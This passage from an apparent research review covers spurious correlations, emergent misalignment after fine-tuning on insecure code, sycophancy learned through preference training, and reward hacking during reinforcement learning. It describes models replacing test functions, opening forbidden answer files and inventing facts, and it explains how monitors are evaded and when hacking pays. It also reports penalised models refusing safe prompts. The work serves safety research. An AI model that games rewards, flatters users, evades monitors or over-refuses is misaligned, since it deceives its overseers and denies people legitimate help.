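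- *A new task.* A classifier for nesting behaviour, built on the same encoder, could use the background as a shortcut if its own training data link the two.

A model can score better and still rely on a shortcut. On medical data, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* found that last-layer retraining could improve performance on the worst group, but the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

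### What happened to the background after an intervention

When the encoder is trainable, a penalty or erasure step can change both the representation and the readout. Fel and colleagues tracked the background in their Waterbirds classifier and found three outcomes.

**The background representation moved to another direction.** When the penalty stayed on the original background direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the difference between the average activations for water and land turned away from that direction. This difference barely moved in ordinary training. The penalty was therefore acting on an outdated direction. Recomputing the direction from the same paired pictures every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With longer intervals, the output's reliance on the background dropped after each update but could grow again before the next, so the right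 interval depends on how fast the encoder learns.

The background disappeared from the layer when the penalty was gradient times input and the direction was updated regularly. The average activations for pictures of the same kind of bird against land and water backgrounds merged. With the gradient penalty, they stayed apart. An encoder can bring gradient times input to zero by no longer representing the background, whereas the gradient penalty reaches zero only if the readout stops responding to the background.

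**Linear erasure at an intermediate layer left the background in a form that a linear probe could barely read.** After the erasure method, LEACE, equalised the average activations, the original probe's direction scored an AUC of 0.44 for detecting the background and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. The penalties at the same layer left the background readable by the original probe.

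A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear probe finds. Suppose land pictures have the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and water pictures have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates land from water. A nonlinear probe that checks whether the signs match is always right.

### Five levels of checking

Optimising against a detector can make that detector less informative, so a low reading afterwards does not show that the concept has gone. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of checking, each of which keeps less of the original detector:

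1. Reuse the same linear probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Look for the concept at another layer.
5. Use another model to examine the input or output.

The first three separate the outcomes at a given layer.

| Background at this layer | Same probe | New linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original direction | Works | Works | Works |
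| In another direction | Weakens or fails | Works | Works |
| In a nonlinear form only | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Absent | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The fourth level matters because later layers can make a concept easier to detect. After LEACE, linear probes could detect the background again within two layers, so the rest of the network still had access to it. At the fifth level, another model can report that a picture contains water, but this does not show whether the bird classifier encodes it.

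A nonlinear probe's failure is also weaker evidence when the probe has less capacity. At the last layer, Fel and colleagues used a probe with more capacity than the classifier's own readout, so its failure is good evidence that the readout cannot use the background either. If a probe fails at an earlier layer, the layers above might still extract something it missed.

How much the probes could still detect depended on the penalty and the layer. At the last layer, the original probe's AUC stayed near 1 with the gradient penalty and two noise-based penalties, while the penalties that gave the highest accuracy moved both the original and the nonlinear probe towards chance. At the intermediate layer, the original probe's AUC stayed between 0.98 and 1 with every penalty. The highest worst-group accuracy there was 3.9 points lower than at the last layer, or about five of the group's 128 pictures,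 averaged over three runs.

These probes measure how well the network encodes the background, so they don't show whether it also encodes birds better. Fel and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each class output. The images showed mainly branches and water after ordinary training, and birds after training with the penalties. Heatmaps also shifted from the background to the bird. But both techniques start from the output, so a new readout on an unchanged representation could produce the same shift. A more direct comparison would be to fit new readouts to the penalised and ordinary encoders on the same balanced images, as Izmailov and colleagues did for Group DRO.

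### Erase the concept or keep it readable?

If a layer contains no information about the background, nothing that receives only that layer's output can rely on the background. Erasure is therefore attractive when developers plan to share an encoder with people who will train new readouts on skewed data. They could reintroduce the background information if they also retrain the encoder.

Erasure has other drawbacks. Someone who later wants to sort the same pictures by habitat will need the background. When the intended and spurious features overlap, removing the spurious one may also damage the intended one. The LEACE result also shows that developers can easily mistake a linear probe's failure to detect a feature for successful erasure.

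The background is easier to monitor if a probe can read it from the representation, but an alarm based only on the probe would go off for every picture with water, whether or not the water affected the model's prediction.

Leaving a concept readable lets developers change its amount in the activations and see whether the output changes. For birds, they can run much the same test by swapping the background in the picture. But when a concept is hard to edit in the input, such as the severity of an illness in an X-ray, a reliable direction in the activations may be the only practical way to run the test. So when the same developers control both the encoder and the readout and can keep testing them, it seems better to reduce reliance on the concept while leaving it readable.

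## Does this work when language models are fine-tuned?

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples of some task. The examples usually share more than the task, such as a tone, a political slant or an apparent motive, and the model can learn that too. This shared property is often in the answers rather than the inputs. A bird classifier with a shortcut misclassifies birds in unusual places, but a fine-tuned language model can show the shared property even in conversations unrelated to the task.

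### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on code with security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues explain this as a spurious correlation in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026). The language model that wrote the training code had instructions to hide subtle vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would, so every example combined the task of writing vulnerable code with the persona of someone who means harm.

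If x is a prompt, y an answer and p a persona that the model might adopt, then

P(y | x) = sum over personas p of P(y | x, p) × P(p | x)

Before fine-tuning, the probability of a persona given the prompt, P(p | x), varies with the prompt, so a child's question makes a teacher more likely and a security question makes an engineer more likely. Fine-tuning on the insecure code raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt. Suppose that persona gives a harmful answer to some everyday question half the time and the other personas never do. If the malicious persona's probability rises from 0.1% to 20%, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 10%.

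In a control experiment that supports this account, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as educational material, and the broad misalignment did not appear. So the insecure code alone does not cause the misalignment, and its framing matters. The experiment does not show that the model represents a persona.

Since every training example has the malicious framing, the data are perfectly confounded and contain no counterexamples to reweight.

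### How GRASP works

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who work at Spotify and University College London, propose a method called GRASP that needs no label for the persona. It builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction ΔW to each weight matrix. Any such correction is a sum of simple patterns, each of which reads one direction v in the layer's input and writes one direction u in its output. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds these patterns and ranks them by strength. GRASP then has three steps:

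1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest pattern in ΔW, given by its top singular vectors u and v. Keep these vectors and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on the same data, but remove the part of each gradient g that matches the pattern: g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ is the amount of the pattern in the gradient. For example, if ΔW = [[3, 0], [0, 1]], the strongest pattern is the top-left entry. Removing this pattern from a later gradient [[5, 2], [1, 4]] gives [[0, 2], [1, 4]].

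The original weights along the pattern don't change, so the model can still use what it had already learned there. Like a reliance penalty, this is meant to keep training from adding new reliance on the pattern while leaving the concept intact.

GRASP works only if the strongest pattern is the spurious one. To prove that it finds the right pattern, the team splits each example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and makes three assumptions:

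1. *The spurious part is coherent.* Every example pushes the weights along the same pattern, with output direction u_S and input direction v_S. Only the strength of the push varies, and its average is α.
2. *The task is complex.* The average task gradient μ is spread about evenly over r patterns, so none is stronger than ‖μ‖/√r, where ‖μ‖ is the gradient's overall size. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords written into the program. Individual examples also vary around μ by a typical amount of at most τ.
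3. *The spurious part is surprising.* α is much larger than ‖μ‖ and than τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The reasoning is that a pretrained model can already write some code but has no reason to expect that every author is malicious, so it has more to learn about the author.

The theorem then gives a lower limit on how well the strongest pattern matches the spurious one:

|u · u_S| × |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(α√r) − (a term that shrinks in proportion to τ/(α√N))

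A perfect match would be 1. If α is five times ‖μ‖ and the task is spread over 16 patterns, the middle term is 2/(5 × 4) = 0.1, so with enough examples the match is at least about 0.9. If the spurious part is only half as strong as the task, the term is 2/(0.5 × 4) = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even with a match of 0.9, removing the pattern can leave √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the size of the spurious gradient.

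The assumptions supply the extra information that, by Lin and colleagues' impossibility result, training data alone cannot provide.

### Results on three datasets

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on the insecure code, conversations with subtly wrong medical advice, and financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The model trained on insecure code has 32 billion parameters, and the other two have 1.5 billion each. The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers. Political lean is scored from 0 (left) to 1 (right), based on answers about non-financial topics such as immigration.

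| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial posts | Lean of 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

On the insecure code, the task score is the share of new coding prompts for which the model writes vulnerable code. GRASP kept 98% of the ordinary model's score after three passes through the data, but only 92% after two. It produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, even with incoherent answers included. Including them raised the ordinary model's rate to 59.1%. The 800 attempts covered only eight different questions.

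The team also tried the same gradient step with a direction derived from answers that a judge had labeled aligned or misaligned. Counting incoherent answers, misalignment was 1.0% after one pass but 9.8% after two, a rebound that GRASP did not show. The team attributes the rebound to the model learning new directions for the persona, much as the bird classifier moved its background representation away from a fixed penalty.

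The fivefold reduction in the medical test is based on few answers, a drop from about 22 of 800 (2.7%) to 4 (0.5%). The task was to give bad medical advice, so the score measures how closely the model followed that style on medical questions.

The political result is weaker than it first appears. Relative to the original model's lean of 0.336, GRASP cut the drift from 0.137 to 0.061. But the model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice before any fine-tuning. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered that score, though GRASP lowered it less.

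### When the task is the strongest signal

GRASP blocks the strongest pattern, whether or not the developer wants the model to learn it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer in Spanish, using transcripts that also have a slight political slant. Every example shares the change of language, so the task is coherent and not complex. If the first fine-tune learns Spanish with strength 3 and the slant with strength 1, GRASP blocks the Spanish and lets the model learn the slant. If the strengths are reversed, GRASP blocks the slant and lets the model learn Spanish, as the company wants.

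Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that removing a pattern that encoded the task would destroy task performance, and they point out that the insecure-code model kept nearly all of its performance. This is good evidence that the assumption held for that dataset. However, they chose three datasets with varied tasks, where the assumption was likely to hold, so their results do not cover a case like the Spanish one.

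Developers can check whether one pattern in the weight change is much stronger than the others. The strongest pattern was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next in the medical tests and 2.8 times as strong in the political tests. This gap shows that one pattern dominates the weight change but not whether it is spurious, so the team recommends that someone who knows the domain inspect it. Developers could also tell from a sharp fall in the task score that they had blocked the wrong pattern.

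### Methods that need the concept named

Developers who already know which concept they want to keep out can also use *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which removes the concept's directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning so that training cannot rely on them. In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' comparison on the insecure code, a version that found the directions with principal component analysis reduced misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, with a task score of 84.8%. A version that used a sparse autoencoder reduced misalignment to 2.4%, with a task score of 87.3%. GRASP did better on both measures after three passes, but after two passes its task score was 86.2%, between the scores of the two versions.

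Removing a direction only when the model is in use can do more damage. On the medical data, this lowered misalignment to 0.3%, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions, and its task score fell from 2.28 to 1.18.

Two other methods add the unwanted concept during training instead of removing it. *Preventative steering* pushes the activations towards the concept while the model trains, and *inoculation prompting* adds an instruction that asks for it. Developers take the push or the instruction away afterwards. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study that shares many authors with Fel and colleagues' work, describe both as ways of "explaining away" a concept. In the standard theory of training on preferences, the best model gives an answer y to a prompt x with a probability proportional to

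π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and β limits how far training can move the model. If part of the reward goes to a concept, training makes the concept more common. But if the push or the instruction has already made it as common as the reward favours, training has nothing to add. Suppose a model is cheerful in 20% of its answers and the preferred answers are cheerful 80% of the time. If developers steer the model to 80% during training and then stop, it should return to about 20%.

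Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by planting traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in the training data for 5% of prompts. The traits were much less common in models trained with steering or inoculation prompting than in models trained without either. Filtering out the words that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was diffuse. Because the researchers had planted the traits, they knew exactly which ones to steer towards or ask for, and the data contained clear examples of them.

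### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A model can also learn a behaviour that its training examples do not visibly contain. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this stage for OLMo 3, a language model with published training data and intermediate versions. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The version with 7 billion parameters switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

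Almost nothing in the roughly 260,000 preference pairs seems to explain the sycophancy. Only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and none of them shows sycophantic agreement. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

The effect seems to come from which models wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on only these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels but kept the prompts and answers, the rate was 0.6%. They also trained on answers from 15 pairings of models, and the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation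 in the results.

Any feature that distinguishes the large model's answers from the small model's predicts the chosen label, and training on these pairs also increases sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of that increase, which suggests that the model learns mainly from the contrast between the two sets of answers.

The signal is also spread across too many training pairs to filter out. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers' activations matched the overall change DPO made to the model. Removing the top 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same technique had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect.

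Fel and colleagues repeated the search with a language model as judge. The judge flagged under 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and more of the rejected answers than of the chosen ones. Using a sycophancy probe to remove 30,000 pairs lowered the rate only slightly.

They then trained on the unchanged data with a reliance penalty. The score they protected was the *preference margin*, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. They computed the concept direction as a difference of means in the model before DPO. With the gradient-times-input penalty, sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level, and average accuracy on six general benchmarks was close to that of ordinary DPO. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

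Preventative steering with the same direction did moderately well. Inoculation prompting, data filtering and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which limits sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. Other reliance penalties did no better either, including shuffle, which had done best at the bird classifier's intermediate layer. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need some visible sign of the behaviour in the data. They knew from Blank and colleagues that sycophancy would rise and built a direction for it, so their own method did not discover the problem.

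Someone reading the preference pairs one by one would probably have approved this dataset. Testing the models that wrote the answers would have given a better warning. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar sycophancy rates. It may also help to compare all the chosen answers with all the rejected ones. Bhalla and colleagues did this for OLMo 3's preference data, using features from a sparse autoencoder, and found that training on the data made a model's safeguards easier to bypass through prompting.

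How much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training depends on the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models on three other benchmarks and found that every model already had at least 92% of its later score before preference training. The benchmark most similar to Blank and colleagues' test challenges correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, and OLMo 3's sycophancy rate on it rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during DPO. By these measures, a penalty that keeps sycophancy at its level before preference training can leave most of it in place.

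### Biases in reward models

Some developers train a separate *reward model* on the preference data to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Any bias in the scores can then pass to the language model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. The scores depended on the order of the options and on an answer's length, expression of uncertainty, agreement with the user and resemblance to particular models' writing.

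Their correction applies the simple form of erasure to the final layer of a trained reward model. For length, the erased direction is the difference between the mean representations of wordy and concise correct answers.

The correction worked well for length. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Several newer models favoured short answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. The correction reduced this bias too.

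Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the correction reduced this drop in all five models. It also reduced the effect of the options' order in three of them. With all three corrections together, average accuracy on the separate benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Some directions also carried useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for "high confidence" over "low confidence" and whether it got the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another, where removing only half worked better.

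Sycophancy was hard to correct this way. On questions where a reward model could pick the right answer on its own, a user's wrong suggestion led it to prefer the wrong answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. The OLMo 3 experiment did not test this tradeoff, because the model's first answer was always correct and every challenge was mistaken. It therefore cannot show whether a model trained with the penalty would still accept a valid correction.

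## Does this work in reinforcement learning, where the shortcut earns reward?

Developers can inspect every fine-tuning example before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own examples as it trains, so a shortcut missing from the first thousand answers can dominate the next thousand. A common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times, scores each answer, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If an answer earns full reward through a loophole, GRPO strengthens it as much as a legitimate solution with the same score.

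A model can come to rely on a shortcut quickly. Fel and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles, and at first it cheated in about 15% of attempts by opening a forbidden file that gave away the target number. Within ten updates, it did so in every attempt. Rising reward can't be used to detect cheating, because reward rises whether the model is solving the task or cheating. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Training multiplied its reward by 4.7 but its accuracy by only 1.1. A detector therefore has to run throughout training, on a model that changes in response to it.

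### What a detector can measure

A *judge* is a language model that reads each answer and scores it for signs of cheating. Developers can describe those signs in general terms, without knowing the loophole. A probe uses the activations of the model being trained, which are easy to collect because the model computes them anyway, but developers must supply labelled examples of cheating and honest work. Unsupervised measures need no labels because they are based on side effects of a hack, such as unusually little effort or an unusual gradient (the change that an answer would make to the model's weights).

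Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure effort with a method called TRACE. It cuts the model's written reasoning short at several points, forces an answer at each one, and estimates the expected reward. Suppose an honest model would earn 0.1 after a quarter of its reasoning, 0.3 after half, 0.6 after three quarters and 0.9 at the end. A model that exploits a leaked answer might earn 0.9 at every point. The averages are 0.475 and 0.9, and TRACE treats the high one as a sign of hacking. (It uses the area under the whole curve.)

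Wang and colleagues report that TRACE improved on their strongest judge of written reasoning by more than 65% in mathematics, and on a smaller judge by more than 30% in coding. They also used TRACE to discover unknown loopholes during training. The method assumes that the hack is easier than the task, much as Just Train Twice assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn. A question that the model can answer from memory might therefore look like a hack. TRACE also requires the model to write out its reasoning, because the method works by cutting that reasoning short.

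### Real and simulated detectors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), is the most systematic comparison of judges and probes so far. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, without written reasoning in three environments, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

In the coding environment, a solution earns 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for compiling. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code. If the model defines its own function with that name, that function replaces the real tests, so any solution passes if the function is empty. Without a detector, the model learned this hack in all ten runs.

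One detector was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which was given a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. The other was a probe trained on examples of deception and sycophancy from other datasets. An answer lost 3 points if the detector flagged it. Most runs still ended in hacking with either detector.

Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, leaving 90%, 70% or 50% of them correct. The simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy. Models can learn to get past a detector without dropping the behaviour it targets, but random errors give them no pattern to learn.

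Accuracy measured before training also poorly predicted which real judge would work. On a fixed set of answers, Qwen3 235B was right 85.7% of the time and another judge, GLM 5.1, was right 85.2% of the time. The model solved 12.7% of test problems after training against Qwen3 235B and 19.4% after training against GLM 5.1.

A probe trained on hacks from the same coding environment worked much better. It suppressed hacking in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its training examples and in seven new runs. But the model had already learned the hack in those three runs, and someone had to label the examples, so a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have them.

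### When does hacking stop paying?

Wong and colleagues explain part of the pattern by comparing what a hack and an honest attempt earn on average. Let h be the share of hacks that the detector catches, f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. If every answer compiles and every hack passes, then

hack: 3 + 0.5 − 3h

honest attempt: 3s + 0.5 − 3f

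The honest solve rate was about 35% when hacking broke out. With a 90%-accurate simulated detector, h is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so a hack earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.05 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25. The 1.25 figure applies if false alarms fall on failed honest attempts as well as correct ones. If they fell only on correct ones, it would be about 1.45.

To find the break-even accuracy a, set h = a and f = 1 − a:

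3.5 − 3a = 3s + 0.5 − 3(1 − a), so a = 1 − s/2

At a solve rate of 35%, the detector must be more than 82.5% accurate for honest answers to earn more reward than the shortcut. The same formulas apply to the real detectors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured on fixed sets of answers.

| Detector | Hacks caught | False alarms | Average for a hack | Average for an honest attempt |
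|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 85.7% accurate | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge is more accurate than the break-even figure, yet hacking still earns slightly more reward than not hacking. The break-even formula assumes that false alarms and missed hacks are equally common, but the judge's accuracy comes largely from raising few false alarms, and it misses a third of the hacks.

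Average reward does not fully explain the results. With the 70% simulated detector, a hack earns more than twice as much as an honest attempt, yet that detector did at least as well as the real ones.

The break-even accuracy also depends on how many of the problems the model can solve. It is 90% if the model can solve only 20% of them and 75% if it can solve half. Wong and colleagues found that easier training problems reduced hacking with and without a detector. Without one, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. The formula cannot explain this reduction without a detector, since an unpunished hack always earns the maximum reward. Wong and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of correct answers reinforces honest solving before the model finds the hack.

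For a penalty of P points instead of 3, the break-even accuracy is

a = 1/2 + 3(1 − s)/(2P)

With the penalty doubled to 6, the detector needs to catch only about 66% of hacks to remove the incentive to hack. With the penalty halved to 1.5, it would need to catch 115%, so hacking earns more reward even with a perfect detector. In the experiments, weak penalties did not reduce hacking. A very strong penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score and could reach 6 points, made 40% of runs collapse into giving only wrong answers.

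### Sycophancy and invented facts

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other environments. In the medical one, a patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. In the biography environment, the model earns reward for the number of facts, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing, with the number of facts counting double. The model learned to exploit this weighting by inventing facts.

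Wong and colleagues improved the designs by lowering the threshold for flagging an answer, using easier training questions and switching to a stronger judge. When they used probes, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.

In the medical task, the improved judge cut sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points and the improved probe by 22.4, compared with training without a detector. Both brought it down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance did not change with the judge and fell by 1.2 points with the probe.

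The medical probe was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.65. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of sycophantic answers, flagged 10% of the others, and did not reduce sycophancy. The second design, which lowered the threshold among other changes, succeeded. At the lower threshold, the probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers and flagged 48% of the others. Its accuracy went from 62% to 61%, so nobody could have predicted the second design's success from accuracy alone.

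In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, while the improved probe cut it by only about 9. The probe had caught 68% of the invented biographies in earlier data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Even the judge only partly restored accuracy. The share of facts that checked out was 11% without a detector, 32% with the judge, and 49% in a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

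Dropping flagged answers is gentler than penalising them, but it can leave the wrong behaviour in place. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every successful hack, four of ten coding runs still ended in hacking. The labels did not count an answer as a hack if it tried to replace the tests and failed, or if it replaced them unnecessarily but solved the problem correctly. Both kinds of answer stayed in the training data, and the model learned from them to replace the tests.

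A detector can also miss attempted shortcuts if it is trained only on ones that worked. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 coding attempts, recording separately whether the model tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut worked. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful shortcuts were poor at recognising attempted ones, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65. Detectors trained on attempted shortcuts scored between 0.96 and 0.998.

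### Penalties that worked

Jiang and colleagues also used their probe as a penalty while training Qwen3-8B to write code. Under ordinary GRPO, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. Penalties worth 2 or 10 times the reward for passing cut that share to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, but only about half of these also passed hidden tests.

A penalty worth half the reward left the cheating share at 81%. Passing earns 1 point, so a shortcut still earns 0.5 even when the probe detects it with full confidence, while an honest failure earns 0. GRPO compares answers within a group, so it favours the detected shortcut whenever the model cannot solve the problem honestly.

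Fel and colleagues obtained their best reinforcement-learning results on the number puzzles, with the model Qwen3.5-9B. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt includes a range that contains the target and an instruction not to open a second file where the exact target is written. A correct solution on the first try earns 1 point.

Their method scores each attempt by its strongest activation along a concept direction for cheating and compares that score with those of other attempts at the same puzzle. An attempt that scores one standard deviation above the average loses up to 0.4 points. Ordinary GRPO and a penalty along a random direction both drove honest solving to zero. With every version of the penalty along the cheating direction, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates and ended up solving 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Dropping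 the cheating attempts from training worked in only one of three runs, in line with Wong and colleagues' result.

The probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across cheating and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training could also lower the penalty by changing the activations that the probe reads, but a newly fitted linear probe still worked.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which had not been part of the training. Here the forbidden file contained the solution itself.

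| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO on number puzzles | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | 0.4% or less | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model's activations | 0.4% or less | 71% |

The two tasks differ, but they offer nearly the same shortcut, so the result does not show whether the model would also avoid rewriting tests or inventing facts.

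### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied the differences between these studies one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. A likely explanation is that the results depend on how much reward the model can earn without the shortcut. In the number puzzles, the target is always the lowest value in the stated range. A model that learns this can earn nearly full reward without the file, so a modest penalty is enough to make the shortcut less rewarding than honest solving. By contrast, many of Wong and colleagues' coding problems were too hard for the model to solve honestly.

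The same detail weakens the claim that the model learned to solve the puzzles for the right reason. In the training puzzles, the target is the lowest value. If other puzzles did not follow this pattern, it would be a spurious feature, and penalizing the model for opening the file does nothing to discourage it from relying on that feature.

The hack in the puzzles is also easier to define because it is a single action that the prompt explicitly forbids. Wong and colleagues' prompts did not forbid replacing the tests or inventing facts. A model can replace tests in many ways, and an invented date looks much like a real one.

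Training the detector on examples from the same model doing the same kind of task also seems to help. Jiang and colleagues trained their probe this way, and Wong and colleagues did the same for the probe that worked in their coding environment. But this cannot fully explain why some detectors work, because one of Fel and colleagues' successful directions came from general software tasks instead of number puzzles.

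The evidence for the favourable results is also weaker in some respects. Fel and colleagues averaged three runs per method, while Wong and colleagues averaged ten. Jiang and colleagues ran more, but they prompted the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so cheating was far more common than it would be under a neutral prompt. This makes hacks easy to study, but a probe that works on cheating the prompt invited may work less well on cheating that emerges unprompted.

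A probe adds little when the hack is visible in the output. If a model cheats by copying a wrong answer printed in the prompt, a program can catch it by comparing the model's answer with the printed one. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier using 22 features of the finished code and tests reached an AUC of 0.985. The best probe that read only the activations already computed while the model wrote its code reached 0.987, and combining several probes with the simple features gave 0.997. Unlike the simple classifier, the probes could work before the model had finished writing.

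### Rewarding a model with its own probes

Hallucination is a better case for probes because checking a factual claim is slow and expensive. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, using labels from a larger model with web search. Some probes find claims that are probably false. The model then corrects or retracts each claim, and other probes grade the result. Those grades are the reward in reinforcement learning.

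The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not alter the activations they read for a given text. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which Goodfire says would have paid for only three to five steps with a web-searching judge.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts. Only about 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from the effect of corrections on the text that followed them, and about 12.5 from the corrections themselves. Both of these gains from corrections require the probes to keep running when people use the model, and the 58% figure also involves choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections.

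Goodfire's probes targeted the same behaviour as the probe that failed in the biography task, but under easier conditions. They were trained on the model's own answers to similar prompts, whereas Wong and colleagues' probe was trained on an existing dataset. They also had no competing reward to overcome. In the biography task, each invented fact earned extra points, up to a limit of 15 facts, and the probe's effect on the reward had to outweigh those points. Goodfire's result therefore shows that a probe can supply a useful reward, which is easier than counteracting a bad one.

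A reward that comes entirely from activations can also overcorrect a model's behaviour. Fel and colleagues used one to discourage harmful answers in two models. On a set of harmful requests, the average harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts. With longer training, the answers turned into repeated refusals or long moralising passages, which still received low harmfulness scores.

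### How far does unchecked hacking spread?

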